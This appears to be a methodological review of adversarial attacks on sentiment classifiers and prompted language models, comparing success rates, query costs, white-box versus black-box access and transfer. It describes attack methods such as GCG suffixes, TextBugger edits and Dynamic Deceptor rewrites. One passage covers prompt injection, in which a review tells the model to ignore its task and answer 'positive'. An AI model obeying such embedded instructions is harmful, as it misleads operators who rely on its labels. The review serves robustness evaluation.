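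Compression is easy to overlook because a compressed model may keep the same name. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines language models after low-rank compression, which replaces large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones. Its sentiment test measures how far accuracy falls from ordinary SST-2 sentences to a ready-made set of altered ones. A company that runs a compressed model would need to run such a test on its own copy, and preferably a fresh attack, because the ready-made sentences were designed to fool other models.

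Clean accuracy is a rough check on whether two studies attacked the same classifier. On MR, Saxena's BERT and the supposedly identical one that Jin and colleagues used differed by four points. Clean accuracy does not always belong in the calculation of the success rate, though. *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack only on reviews that the target had already labelled correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus that figure.

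### Larger models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether size alone makes a classifier harder to attack. They turned Pythia language models, which share the same design and training text, into classifiers by fine-tuning each on 20,000 examples. After they replaced the final layer, the models ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters.

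The study's main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), is a white-box method that adds ten tokens after the review. It uses the target classifier's gradients to find promising replacements for those tokens, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. On IMDB, its median success rate over at least three random seeds was almost 100% against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest.

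Larger models were not more robust on every task. In spam detection, one 50-fold increase in size made the attack more successful, and when the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. A second family, Qwen2.5, also seemed to become more robust with size on IMDB, but the differences between its models were generally smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and suspect that Qwen's very large training set also played a role. A buyer therefore can't assume that a bigger sentiment classifier is safer.

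Comparisons between model sizes also depend on how much computation the attacker uses. GCG needed more rounds to reach a given success rate on larger Pythia models, but a similar number on Qwen models of different sizes. Each round takes more computation on a larger model, so attacking it takes more computation even when the number of rounds is the same.

These results concern added text, so they may not apply to attacks that substitute synonyms. A large model could learn to ignore gibberish at the end of a review and still misclassify a review with a reworded sentence. The attack can also add sentiment words. One published variant inserts the tokens near the end of the review instead of after it, and the text it adds to a rave review of a comedy series includes both "badly" and "masterpiece". Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand to confirm that the attack had not changed the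 true labels.

Training models on attacked examples had a larger and more reliable effect than increasing their size. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But in a spam test, models that had learned to resist text added at the end were not reliably protected against text added at the beginning. A description of a target classifier should therefore include any attacks that its developers used in training.

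### Language models that classify from a prompt

The classifiers in Howe and colleagues' study always return one of the permitted labels. Many companies instead use a general-purpose language model without fine-tuning it. They give it the review with an instruction such as "Answer positive or negative", and software converts the reply into a label. The target then consists of the model version, the instruction, any examples in it, the settings for generating a reply and the rule for reading that reply. The best-documented tests of this kind used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old, so their success rates are historical, although the difficulties of measurement remain.

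*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Adversarial GLUE, a set of texts altered to fool BERT-like classifiers. The paper used three prompts: a short one, one with a more detailed task description, and one warning the model that an adversary might have added typos or replaced words. The table shows accuracy on SST-2.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, altered | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, altered |
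|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.2% | 62.6% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed task description | 82.6% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 68.0% |
| Warning about attacks | 82.2% | 58.7% | 88.0% | 75.1% |

On sentiment, the warning raised GPT-4's accuracy on altered sentences by about 5 points compared with the short prompt and lowered GPT-3.5's by about 4. This widened GPT-4's lead on altered text from 7 points to 16. *DecodingTrust* found no significant effect of the prompt when it averaged over all its tasks.

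### Replies that are not labels

A prompted model can also give an answer that is not one of the allowed options. *DecodingTrust* calls the frequency of such answers the answer nonexistence rate. GPT-4 often replied that the sentiment was neutral, which was not an option, while GPT-3.5 tended to reply that the sentence was unclear or ungrammatical. With the warning prompt, altering the texts raised GPT-3.5's rate across all tasks from 2.6% to 9.8%.

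Researchers have to decide how to count neutral answers and refusals. Suppose a model first labels 900 reviews correctly. After the attack, it labels 600 of them correctly and 200 incorrectly, calls 60 neutral and refuses to classify 40.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opposite label counts | 200 / 900 | 22.2% |
| Anything except the correct label counts | 300 / 900 | 33.3% |
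| Leave out replies without a valid label | 200 / 800 | 25.0% |

The best rule for counting neutral replies and refusals depends on what the software does with them. If a shop hides only reviews labelled negative, "neutral" is as useful as "positive" to an attacker who wants a complaint to stay visible. If the software sends every unclear reply to a person, a refusal counts as a failed attack. Leaving out refusals, as *PivotAttack* does, suits neither case well, because altering a review can cause a refusal.

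Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can also label the same review positive on one run and negative on the next. Suppose a model mislabels a certain kind of review 3% of the time by chance. An attack that tries nine versions of each review and needs only one error would appear to flip 24% of them, even if its changes had no effect. Researchers can check for this by submitting the unaltered review nine times. They can also resubmit each successful version and count it only if the model keeps giving the wrong label.

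The attack in *From Insight to Exploit* accepts only rewritten texts that reach a minimum similarity score. Raising the minimum should make the attack harder, but when it was raised from 5 to 7 out of 10, the success rate against GPT-4o on spam messages rose from 48.5% to 51.5%. *From Insight to Exploit* attributes this to differences in the model's output from one query to the next. The test used only about 100 messages, so the increase amounts to three extra successes.

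Developers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. A success rate against "GPT-3.5" is hard to interpret without a version date, and nobody can repeat the test once the developer withdraws that version. Commercial sentiment services have the same problem, since the provider can replace the classifier without telling customers.

### Altering the instruction instead of the review

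Some studies alter the instruction given to the model rather than the review. PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* ranks language models by their robustness to such changes. On SST-2, T5-Large, an older and relatively small model, scores 0.04, while Vicuna, a chatbot model, scores 0.83. The scores are apparently the proportion of accuracy lost, so Vicuna did far worse.

Such results are more relevant to an operator who wants to know whether a typo in the prompt could ruin the classifier. They don't show what a dishonest reviewer could achieve, because a reviewer has no access to the instruction. Each altered instruction affects every review, so a test of 10 instructions on 1,000 reviews contains 10 attacks, and its margin of error is much wider than it would be for 10,000 independent attacks.

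A reviewer can, however, use prompt injection, which means putting an instruction inside the review, such as telling the model to ignore its task and answer "positive". In tests on other kinds of text, *From Insight to Exploit* found that these attacks succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time against Llama-3-70B but at most 5.8% of the time against GPT-4o. The paper attributes the lower rate to GPT-4o's training, which taught it to put the operator's instructions above anything in the user's text. Human readers would see the injected command, so prompt injection suits an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed.

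### When a language model writes the attack

In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had the target model write the adversarial reviews itself. Their attack, PromptAttack, gives the model a sentence with its correct label and asks it to rewrite the sentence so that it keeps its meaning but gets a different label. It uses nine instructions, including changing two letters, replacing up to two words with synonyms, paraphrasing the sentence and adding a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3". A filter discards versions that differ too much from the original. The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies any of the remaining versions.

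The table gives success rates on SST-2. In the last two columns, the request also included five worked examples for each instruction.

| Target | Instructions only | With examples | With examples, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 66.8% | 48.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 70.4% | 75.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.0% | 75.2% | 94.1% |

When the target classifier also writes the attack, the success rate depends on both how well it writes attacks and how well it resists them. The smaller Llama model looks much more robust than the larger one when the prompt includes worked examples, but it was probably worse at writing attacks. Xu, Kong and colleagues noticed that it copied the arrows from the examples into its sentences, which the filter then rejected. To compare targets, researchers would need to have one model write the altered reviews for all of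 them.

Much of the success against GPT-3.5 came from having nine attempts. Without worked examples, the synonym instruction alone succeeded 1.4% of the time and the instruction to add a meaningless handle 22.4%, compared with 56.0% for all nine together. For example, after the attack added "@kjdjq2" to a sentence calling a film corny but heartwarming, the model labelled the sentence negative. Some of these flips could have been random variation, because Xu, Kong and colleagues used OpenAI's default settings, which allow the answers to vary. They did name the dated version of the model, "gpt-3.5-turbo-0301".

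They also varied the classification prompt and concluded that giving the model a role always lowers the attack's success rate, so it could serve as a defence. Their SST-2 results contradict this. When the prompt had instructions but no examples, adding a role raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B from 62.0% to 73.2%. For GPT-3.5, the rate barely changed, from 56.7% to 57.3%.

Two years later, *From Insight to Exploit* used PromptAttack as a baseline against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. PromptAttack's success rate was never much above 1%, even without the filter. The texts were spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements, so none of these attacks was on sentiment. The paper mentions SST-2 only in a test of a prompt-injection detector, which made no mistakes on it. The fall from 75% to 1% could therefore reflect the task as much as the model, since two typos are unlikely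 to disguise a slur but might change the label of a lukewarm film review.

The paper's main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses one language model to explain why the target probably chose its label, a second to turn that explanation into instructions for rewriting the text, and a third to carry them out. A fourth scores the similarity between the original and rewritten texts from 1 to 10. If the target still gives the correct label, or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with feedback, for up to eight rounds. A simpler version, Static Deceptor, leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions.

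Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o and on 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B, depending on the dataset. Many of these successes may not be valid. In one published example from the hate speech test, the attack replaces an insult with "this person", which removes much of what made the message offensive. The paper acknowledges that some rewritten texts were less aggressive than the originals. An attack on reviews could similarly soften a complaint until readers no longer recognise it as one. The similarity score might not catch this, so a meaningful success rate would require people to label the sentiment of the rewritten reviews.

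## White-box and black-box access, and the cost of queries

A success rate also depends on what the attacker can find out about the target classifier. If two attackers try to fool the same classifier with the same reviews, the one who can read its parameters should do at least as well as the one who sees only its labels. Published results often seem to contradict this, usually because the attacks had different targets or followed different rules.

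Blind attacks, which use no information about the target, seldom succeed, according to *Learning to Attack* (2020). Score-based and label-only attacks can succeed often, but according to the paper they normally need thousands of queries per text, which is impractical in real attacks. A comparison therefore has to consider both how many queries an attack makes and what information each query returns.

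### TextBugger with and without gradients

Li and colleagues built two versions of TextBugger, which make the same kinds of edits but choose the words in different ways. The white-box version calculates how sensitive the score for the true label y is to each word:

C(x_i) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂x_i

One backward pass through the network, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, gives the derivative for every word at once. The attack represents each word by 300 numbers, so each word's derivative is also 300 numbers. The attacker has to reduce these to one number before sorting the words, and the formula doesn't specify how.

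The black-box version submits each sentence of the review to the classifier separately, discards those whose label differs from the whole review's, and sorts the rest by their score for that label. It then ranks the words in the top sentence by how much deleting each one changes the score, much as TextFooler does, and edits the words in that sentence before moving to the next.

Ranking sentences before words can save many queries. In a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, TextFooler would need 200 queries, one for each deleted word, before changing anything. TextBugger would need ten for the sentences and about 20 for the words in the first sentence it attacks. This approach relies on a few sentences carrying most of the sentiment, so it may work less well on a review whose sentiment builds up gradually.

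Both versions then choose from five edits.

| Edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | A space splits a short word | weak → wea k |
| Delete | One inner letter disappears | awfully → awfuly |
| Swap | Two neighbouring inner letters change places | foolish → fooilsh |
| Substitute a character | A lookalike or a neighbouring key replaces a letter | foolish → fo0lish |
| Substitute a word | One of the five nearest words in a vector space replaces it | foolish → silly |

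The attack tries each edit on the current word and keeps the one that lowers the true label's score the most. The white-box version therefore needs scores to choose edits, and uses gradients only to rank the words. If the similarity between the altered review and the original falls to 0.8 or below, the attack stops processing that review without trying a gentler edit.

### Choosing the new word from the gradient

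Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to choose the replacement as well. Let J be the target's loss, which rises as the score for the true label falls. The estimated rise from replacing word a with word b at position i is

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_i^(b) − ∂J/∂x_i^(a)

One forward pass (an ordinary prediction) and one backward pass give this estimate for every position and every word in the vocabulary. To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising versions of the text at each step. Making r changes takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward ones. Trying every swap directly would take about b × r × L × V queries for a text of L words and a vocabulary of V. With b = 10, r = 3, L = 20 and V = 10,000, HotFlip needs about 30 passes of each kind, while trying every swap would take about six million queries.

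The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the old word and the new one. Replacing a word is a large jump, so the swap with the best estimate may not be the best in practice. The universal-trigger search and GCG, described earlier, reduce this problem by using gradients only to shortlist candidates, which they then test on the target.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional sentiment classifier by swapping words. The classifier was trained on the Stanford treebank from which SST-2 is derived. Each new word had to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and the attack could not replace stop words or merely change a word's form. One or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one example, replacing "good" with "terrific" in "a good name for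 a movie this deliberately obtuse" changed the prediction to positive.

The low rate is due more to these rules than to any weakness in white-box access. Under different constraints, HotFlip flipped 61.8% of MR reviews in Xu and colleagues' evaluation. Ebrahimi and colleagues' own character-level version succeeded 98.2% of the time against a news-topic classifier.

### Working from labels alone

Saxena's TextDecepter makes up for not having the classifier's scores by submitting parts of the review, whose labels flip more easily than the label of the whole review.

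Suppose a target labels this invented review positive: "The plot drags. The acting is superb. The music is lovely. The ending is weak." On their own, the second and third sentences are positive and the other two are negative. TextDecepter joins the negative sentences and adds the positive ones back in different combinations. If adding "The acting is superb" makes the text positive but adding "The music is lovely" does not, the attack starts with the sentence about acting because it is more important.

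The attack then tries synonyms for "superb". There might be none that flips the whole review, but "splendid" might flip the shorter text made of the two complaints and the sentence about acting. The attack keeps "splendid" because this result suggests it is the weaker word. Synonyms that flip the whole review rank first, followed by those that flip the word's own sentence, then those that flip a combination of sentences. The attack tries to replace adjectives, verbs and adverbs before other words, and at the end it reverses any unnecessary replacements.

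BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 30.9% with the combinations, but only to 63.2% without them. Testing them can require many queries, since the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional sentence.

Because Saxena reused Jin and colleagues' classifiers and examples, the results are fairly comparable with TextFooler's, except for BERT, whose clean accuracy differed.

| Test set and target | TextFooler, with scores | Queries | TextDecepter, labels only | Queries |
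|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, WordCNN | 100% | 524 | 80.6% | 1,369 |
| IMDB, WordLSTM | 99.7% | 666 | 64.0% | 1,918 |
| MR, WordCNN | 96.4% | 123 | 75.8% | 133 |
| MR, WordLSTM | 96.2% | 126 | 76.6% | 123 |

The label-only attack's success rate was 19 to 36 percentage points lower, and it needed nearly three times as many queries on the longer reviews. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two attacks rank words and accept synonyms, rather than from the label-only attack's lack of scores.

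### Why TextBugger's two success rates are not comparable

Li and colleagues tested the white-box version on three classifiers they had trained themselves and the black-box version on ten other services and models. These are the results on IMDB.

| Version | Target | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Logistic regression | 82.1% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| White-box | CNN | 89.4% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
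| White-box | LSTM | 90.7% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| Black-box | Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Black-box | Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Black-box | TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 8.9% |
| Black-box | IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Black-box | TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| Black-box | ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| Black-box | Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| Black-box | Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
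| Black-box | Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Black-box | Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

The black-box version had a higher success rate on four of its ten targets than the white-box version had on any classifier. No target appears in both parts of the table, so we can't conclude from these results that the attack worked better without gradients. Azure may have been easier to fool than the logistic regression. The success rate varies by 34 points within the black-box results alone.

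The targets also differed in their training. Li and colleagues trained their own classifiers on IMDB reviews, while fastText was trained on Amazon product reviews and the training data for the commercial services was undisclosed. Several of these other targets were much less accurate than the CNN and LSTM on unaltered film reviews. Low clean accuracy does not fully explain the differences in success rate, however, since Azure and IBM Watson were as accurate as the CNN. The attack's success against a given target also varied between datasets. On IMDB it had its lowest success rate against Mashape, but on MR it succeeded against Mashape 94.8% of the time.

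The white-box baselines in the same study make it doubtful that access was the main factor. Against the LSTM on IMDB, adaptations of FGSM and DeepFool, the two methods from image recognition, succeeded 31.5% and 26.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for TextBugger. All three used gradients, but they changed the text in different ways.

Li and colleagues could have compared the two versions by running the black-box attack on their own CNN or the white-box attack on fastText, which they had downloaded. They report the seconds taken per review, from 0.03 for fastText to 134 for TheySay. These times do not show how many queries the attack used, because they also depend on the speed of each service.

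Some of the targets may have used different sets of labels. ParallelDots returns scores for positive, neutral and negative, and uses the class with the highest score as its label. Because TextBugger is untargeted, changing a complaint's label from negative to neutral would count as a success, but Li and colleagues do not explain how they treated such cases.

How neutral labels were counted could affect both numbers for ParallelDots. If "neutral" counted as a mistake on unaltered reviews, that may partly explain the clean accuracy of 63.5%. If it counted as a success after the attack, the 92.0% success rate may include many reviews that never reached the opposite label. Suppose ParallelDots first labels 635 of 1,000 reviews correctly and the attack changes 584 of those labels, which gives 92.0%. If 200 of the changes were to neutral, only 384 of the 635 reviews, or 60.5%, would have reached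 the opposite label.

Google Cloud and IBM Watson return sentiment scores from −1 to 1, which Li and colleagues divided into negative and positive at zero. A score of 0.01 would then count as positive, although a company using the service might well treat it as neutral.

### A survey with the opposite ranking

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a survey of attacks and defences, concluded that white-box attacks are generally better than black-box ones. They based this on eight published success rates, five on IMDB and three on DBPedia, a set of texts sorted by topic. These rates are hard to compare because the attacks had different targets and followed different rules, and some changed characters while others changed words.

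Only two of the eight results came from black-box attacks. One of them, 97% for a genetic algorithm, was the highest of the five results on IMDB. The ranking therefore depends on DBPedia, where one black-box attack achieved 74.3% and two white-box attacks achieved 84.7% and 99.0%. For TextBugger, Wang and colleagues included the white-box result of 86.7% but none of the black-box results, although they mention in the text that TextBugger reached 100% on several real services. They also list the target for the 86.7% as a character-level CNN, but Li and colleagues list it as an LSTM in their own table.

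They do acknowledge that there were few black-box attacks to compare and that some may be no worse than white-box ones.

### Changing only the access

To measure how access affects success rates, a researcher has to run each attack on the same version of the classifier, with the same reviews, constraints, permitted edits and query limit. One attack would have access to gradients and scores, another only to scores, and a third only to labels. The researcher can then compare any two with McNemar's test.

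*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) came close to this design for gradients and scores. It attacked BERT and an LSTM by replacing words, with replacements drawn from word vectors or from one of two databases of word meanings, HowNet and WordNet. For each source, it kept the constraints fixed and changed only how the attack ranked the words. One attack ranked them by the size of the gradient at each word, another ranked them by deletion, as in TextFooler, and a third took them in random order. All three chose the replacements by score.

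The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Test set and source of words | Gradient | Deletion | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, word vectors | 33.2% (55) | 33.7% (189) | 29.9% (61) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 77.6% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp, WordNet | 53.7% (94) | 54.3% (238) | 53.9% (118) |
| MR, word vectors | 19.8% (14) | 17.0% (29) | 17.6% (12) |
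| MR, HowNet | 56.6% (46) | 53.6% (59) | 48.8% (49) |
| MR, WordNet | 53.4% (24) | 54.0% (40) | 53.4% (24) |

Ranking words by gradient mostly reduced the number of queries, because the attack did not have to delete each word to measure its importance. It had little effect on the success rate. The three-point gaps on MR are within the margin of error for 500 sentences, which is about 6 points if the two rates came from separate samples. The source of the replacement words had a much larger effect than the ranking.

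Yoo and colleagues report that black-box rankings did at least as well as gradients in 12 of 15 experiments, three of which were on a task other than sentiment. Their table shows 12 for the ranking that replaces each word with the unknown-word token, but only nine for the ranking that deletes each word.

In an earlier experiment, Liang and colleagues compared the influential phrases they found using gradients with those they found by blanking out words, a black-box test. About 80% were the same. In customer reviews, they found "disappointed" and "terrible" only with gradients, while in film reviews they found "beautiful" and "charming" only with the black-box test. All four words worked in attacks, so each method had missed useful words.

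### When the better-informed attack loses

With HowNet's replacements on Yelp, the gradient ranking did 14 points worse than deletion, far more than chance would explain. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and use deletion, so on the same target, with the same rules and enough queries, the best white-box attack cannot do worse than the best black-box one. If a particular white-box attack does worse, either its search is weak or the gradients are a poor guide.

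A search can be weak because it commits to a word too early or stops after too few changes. For example, TextBugger abandons a review when one edit takes the similarity below the threshold, but a wider search might have found another edit that stayed above it.

Gradients can mislead because they measure how the score responds to very small changes in a word's vector, while the attacker has to replace the whole word. The score may also be very sensitive to a word that has no suitable synonym. Deleting a word is crude too, but it measures the effect of a real change to the text.

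Wang and colleagues also point to gradient masking, where a classifier's gradients don't help an attacker even though the classifier can still be fooled. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds the numbers in each word vector. A tiny change to the vector usually leaves the rounded numbers the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Replacing the word still changes the rounded numbers and may flip the label. If the developer tests the classifier only with a gradient-based attack, it will look much safer than it is.

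A simple precaution is to run both a white-box and a black-box attack on the same target. If the black-box attack succeeds on more reviews, the white-box rate understates what an attacker with full access could do. Such an attacker could run both, so the relevant rate counts every review that either attack flips.

### Query budgets

Each query to a commercial service costs money, and an account that submits hundreds of versions of one review may attract attention. Researchers therefore sometimes set a query budget for each review and count the attack as a failure if it doesn't succeed within that budget.

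Comparing attacks at a single query budget can favour one over another, so plotting success against queries is more informative. The curve shows the share of attacked reviews that the attack has flipped within each budget. Yoo and colleagues drew such curves up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR. The attacks that ranked words by gradient or at random were ahead at first, while the deletion attack was still using one query per word to rank the words. Deletion outperformed random ranking at all but the smallest budgets.

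*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives three points on such a curve for each test set. It compares TextFooler and TextBugger with five label-only attacks, including its own, all run against BERT.

| Test set | Query limit | TextFooler | TextBugger | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 32.6% | 90.7% |
| MR | 100 | 51.9% | 58.9% | 93.6% |
| MR | 150 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 94.6% |
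| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 44.8% | 87.3% |
| IMDB | 700 | 66.0% | 69.8% | 88.8% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 93.3% |

On MR, TextBugger is ahead at 50 and 100 queries but behind at 150, so a study that tested only one of these budgets could have ranked either attack first, depending on the budget.

The label-only attacks did far better than both, even though they had less information. They begin by replacing random words with synonyms until the label flips, which often happens quickly because they don't try to keep the number of changes small at this stage. They then use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. Guo and colleagues gave all five attacks the same random start, so they have the same success rate at each query budget and differ only in how much closer they bring the text to the original.

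TextFooler and TextBugger work in the other direction, from the original text towards a flip, and under stricter constraints, so the comparison varies both constraints and access. With 400 queries on IMDB, TextFooler changed 3.1% of the words, while four of the label-only attacks changed 14% to 23%. Guo and colleagues' attack, LBA, changed only 4.2%. It uses similarity, fluency and a record of which positions have produced flips to choose which altered versions to query. The averages for words changed cover only successful attacks, and the 40% of reviews on which TextFooler succeeded were probably the easiest, needing few changes.

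Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of reviews altered under the middle budget. Their labels matched the original labels for 90.6% of the reviews LBA altered on IMDB and 70.4% on MR. For HLA, the oldest of the label-only attacks, the IMDB figure was 64.4%. Both attacks had a success rate of 88.8% on IMDB, but multiplying it by the share of matching labels, to adjust for validity, gives about 80% for LBA and 57% for HLA.

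Guo and colleagues also attacked older language models that answer with a label. Within 50 queries, the label-only attacks fooled LLaMA 2 on 89.6% of MR sentences and GPT-4o on 71.7%. The full version name they give for GPT-4o is that of a speech-generating model, so it is unclear which model they tested.

When there is no query budget, papers usually report the average number of queries, which can leave out the queries used on failed attempts. Suppose an attack tries 100 reviews. It flips 80 after 100 queries each and gives up on the other 20 after 400 each. The average is 100 queries if it covers only the successes and 160 if it covers every attempt. But the attack actually needs 200 queries per flipped review, because it makes 16,000 queries in total to flip 80. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* averages over the adversarial examples it generated, so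 failures do not affect its query counts. The gaps it reports are still large. A genetic attack needed at least 20 times as many queries as the paper's own method, and a particle-swarm attack needed at least 50 times as many.

### Costs before the first attack

Attackers can also reduce the number of queries by doing much of the work in advance. Enhos and colleagues report a 99.70% success rate against BERT on IMDB with an average of 27.49 queries, excluding preparation, compared with 99.01% and 106.73 queries for TextFooler.

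They first took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB, other than stop words and names, and selected 100 reviews containing each one. They attacked these reviews repeatedly with their modified TextFooler to build their two lists of substitutions, one for each direction. A substitution scored higher if it lowered the target's confidence, contributed to the flip according to a simpler model of the target, and had often worked before. It scored lower if it changed the meaning.

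During an attack, the program tries substitutions from the matching list in order until the label flips or it has tried 30, and then reverses any that were not needed. Because the ranking is already done, it does not have to delete words one by one.

With these scores alone, the attack succeeded 98.51% of the time with 29.11 queries. To reach 99.70%, Enhos and colleagues first attacked 2,000 randomly chosen reviews from the test set and updated the scores based on what worked. They then evaluated the attack on 1,000 reviews, also chosen at random from the test set. If they drew the two samples independently from IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, about 80 reviews would have been in both.

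The true cost per review depends on how many reviews the attacker alters. If preparation takes P queries, each later attack takes q, and the attacker alters N reviews, then

cost per review = q + P / N

Enhos and colleagues give differing figures for the preparation. One passage mentions a total of 100,000 attacks and another about 250,000 scored pairs of words, while 100 successes on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 words would make two million. As an illustration, if each of the 250,000 pairs took one query and each of the 2,000 prior attacks took 29, P would be 308,000 queries.

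| Reviews altered | Enhos and colleagues' attack, queries per review | TextFooler, queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 335.5 | 106.7 |
| 10,000 | 58.3 | 106.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.6 | 106.7 |

On these assumptions, the preparation saves as many queries as it uses after about 3,900 reviews. If the word lists took two million queries, that would take about 26,000 reviews. The 2,000 prior attacks are not worth running just to save queries. They use about 58,000 queries and save 1.6 per review, so the attacker would have to alter about 36,000 reviews to break even. They add no queries if the attacker wanted to alter those 2,000 reviews anyway.

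The query count that Enhos and colleagues report for TextFooler is puzzling too, because ranking the words of an average IMDB review would alone take about 215 queries, and Jin and colleagues needed 1,134 per review against their BERT. Enhos and colleagues may have attacked shorter passages or counted queries differently. If TextFooler does need 1,134 queries per review, their own preparation saves as many queries as it uses after about 280 reviews.

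Other attacks have similar hidden requirements. Xu and colleagues' grey-box generator needs full access during training. Liang and colleagues needed 116 hours of computation to find influential phrases for the 14 topics in DBPedia, and then about 15 minutes to write each adversarial text.

The target's owner sees only the queries that reach it, so building the word lists on the attacker's own similar classifier takes computing time but cannot reveal the attacker. When Enhos and colleagues did this, without any prior attacks, they still fooled BERT 97.73% of the time with 31.22 queries per review.

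## Attacks built on one classifier and tested on another

Enhos and colleagues' attack used word lists built on a different classifier but still queried BERT about 31 times per review. A pure transfer attack does not query the target while altering the text. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on a source model, keeps the altered reviews that fool it, and submits each one to the target once. Its success depends on how many weaknesses the two classifiers share.

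### Choosing a denominator

Suppose an attack on a source model flips 720 of 1,000 reviews, and the target mislabels 180 of those 720 altered reviews. The target had already mislabelled 60 of the 720 originals, and it labels 10 of those correctly after alteration. The other 50 are still mislabelled, so 130 of the 180 errors are new. The target's clean accuracy on all 1,000 reviews is 91%.

| Reviews in the denominator | Calculation | Rate |
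|---|---|---|
| All test reviews | 180 / 1,000 | 18.0% |
| Those that fooled the source | 180 / 720 | 25.0% |
| Those that fooled the source and that the target first labelled correctly | 130 / 660 | 19.7% |
| All those that the target first labelled correctly | 130 / 910 | 14.3% |

The 19.7% is the best measure of transfer because it excludes reviews the target already misclassified before the attack. The 14.3% is more comparable to the success rate of a direct attack on the same target, since that rate's denominator also includes reviews for which the attack found no adversarial example. If a paper gives only accuracies, readers can divide the fall in accuracy by the clean accuracy on the same originals. Here that gives (660 − 540) / 660, or 18.2%, which is slightly too low because ten reviews that the target classified correctly only after the attack offset ten new errors.

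*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the fooling rate as the most popular measure of transfer. The rate is Q / P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source classifier and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. In the example it is 25%. This definition does not require the target to have labelled the original text correctly, so errors the target was already making can count as transfer.

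### TextBugger's transfer table

TextBugger built adversarial reviews against three of its own classifiers, then tested each set on the other two and on five outside systems. The table shows the success rates on IMDB. The last column shows how often each target mislabels unaltered reviews, calculated from its clean accuracy.

| Target | Built on logistic regression | Built on the CNN | Built on the LSTM | Errors on unaltered reviews |
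|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 17.9% |
| CNN | 20.3% | 90.5% | 23.8% | 10.6% |
| LSTM | 14.5% | 21.2% | 86.6% | 9.3% |
| IBM Watson | 14.5% | 21.2% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Azure | 24.8% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 10.4% |
| Google | 15.1% | 20.4% | 27.4% | 14.7% |
| fastText | 18.8% | 25.3% | 23.1% | 13.3% |
| AWS | 19.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 24.7% |

The attack succeeded on 87% to 95% of reviews against the classifier it was built on, and on 14.5% to 31.4% against other classifiers. Some of the lower rates may reflect only the errors that classifiers make on unaltered reviews. Google mislabelled 15.1% of the reviews altered to fool logistic regression, but it also mislabels 14.7% of unaltered reviews. AWS mislabelled 19.0% of the altered reviews, which is below its error rate on unaltered ones.

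The developers do not state the denominator for these figures, and it affects what the figures mean. If they counted only reviews that the target first labelled correctly, every success in the table is a new error. If they counted all errors, the figures need to be compared with the ordinary errors in the last column. That column probably overstates the ordinary errors for the attacked reviews, because the source had labelled those reviews correctly, and reviews that are easy for one classifier tend to be easy for others.

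The same doubt applies to the MR result that the developers highlight. Sentences altered to fool logistic regression had a 39.5% success rate against Azure, but Azure mislabelled 32.5% of unaltered MR sentences. The success rate against Azure was only 17.7% for sentences altered to fool the LSTM.

The reported figures may also contain copying errors. On IMDB, the LSTM and Watson have identical figures for two of the three sources. On MR, the direct success rate against the LSTM is 88.2% in the transfer table but 80.2% in the main results.

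### How little of TextFooler's attack transferred

Jin and colleagues collected the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool one classifier, then measured the accuracy of two other classifiers on them. The last column below is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy on their sample of 1,000 reviews.

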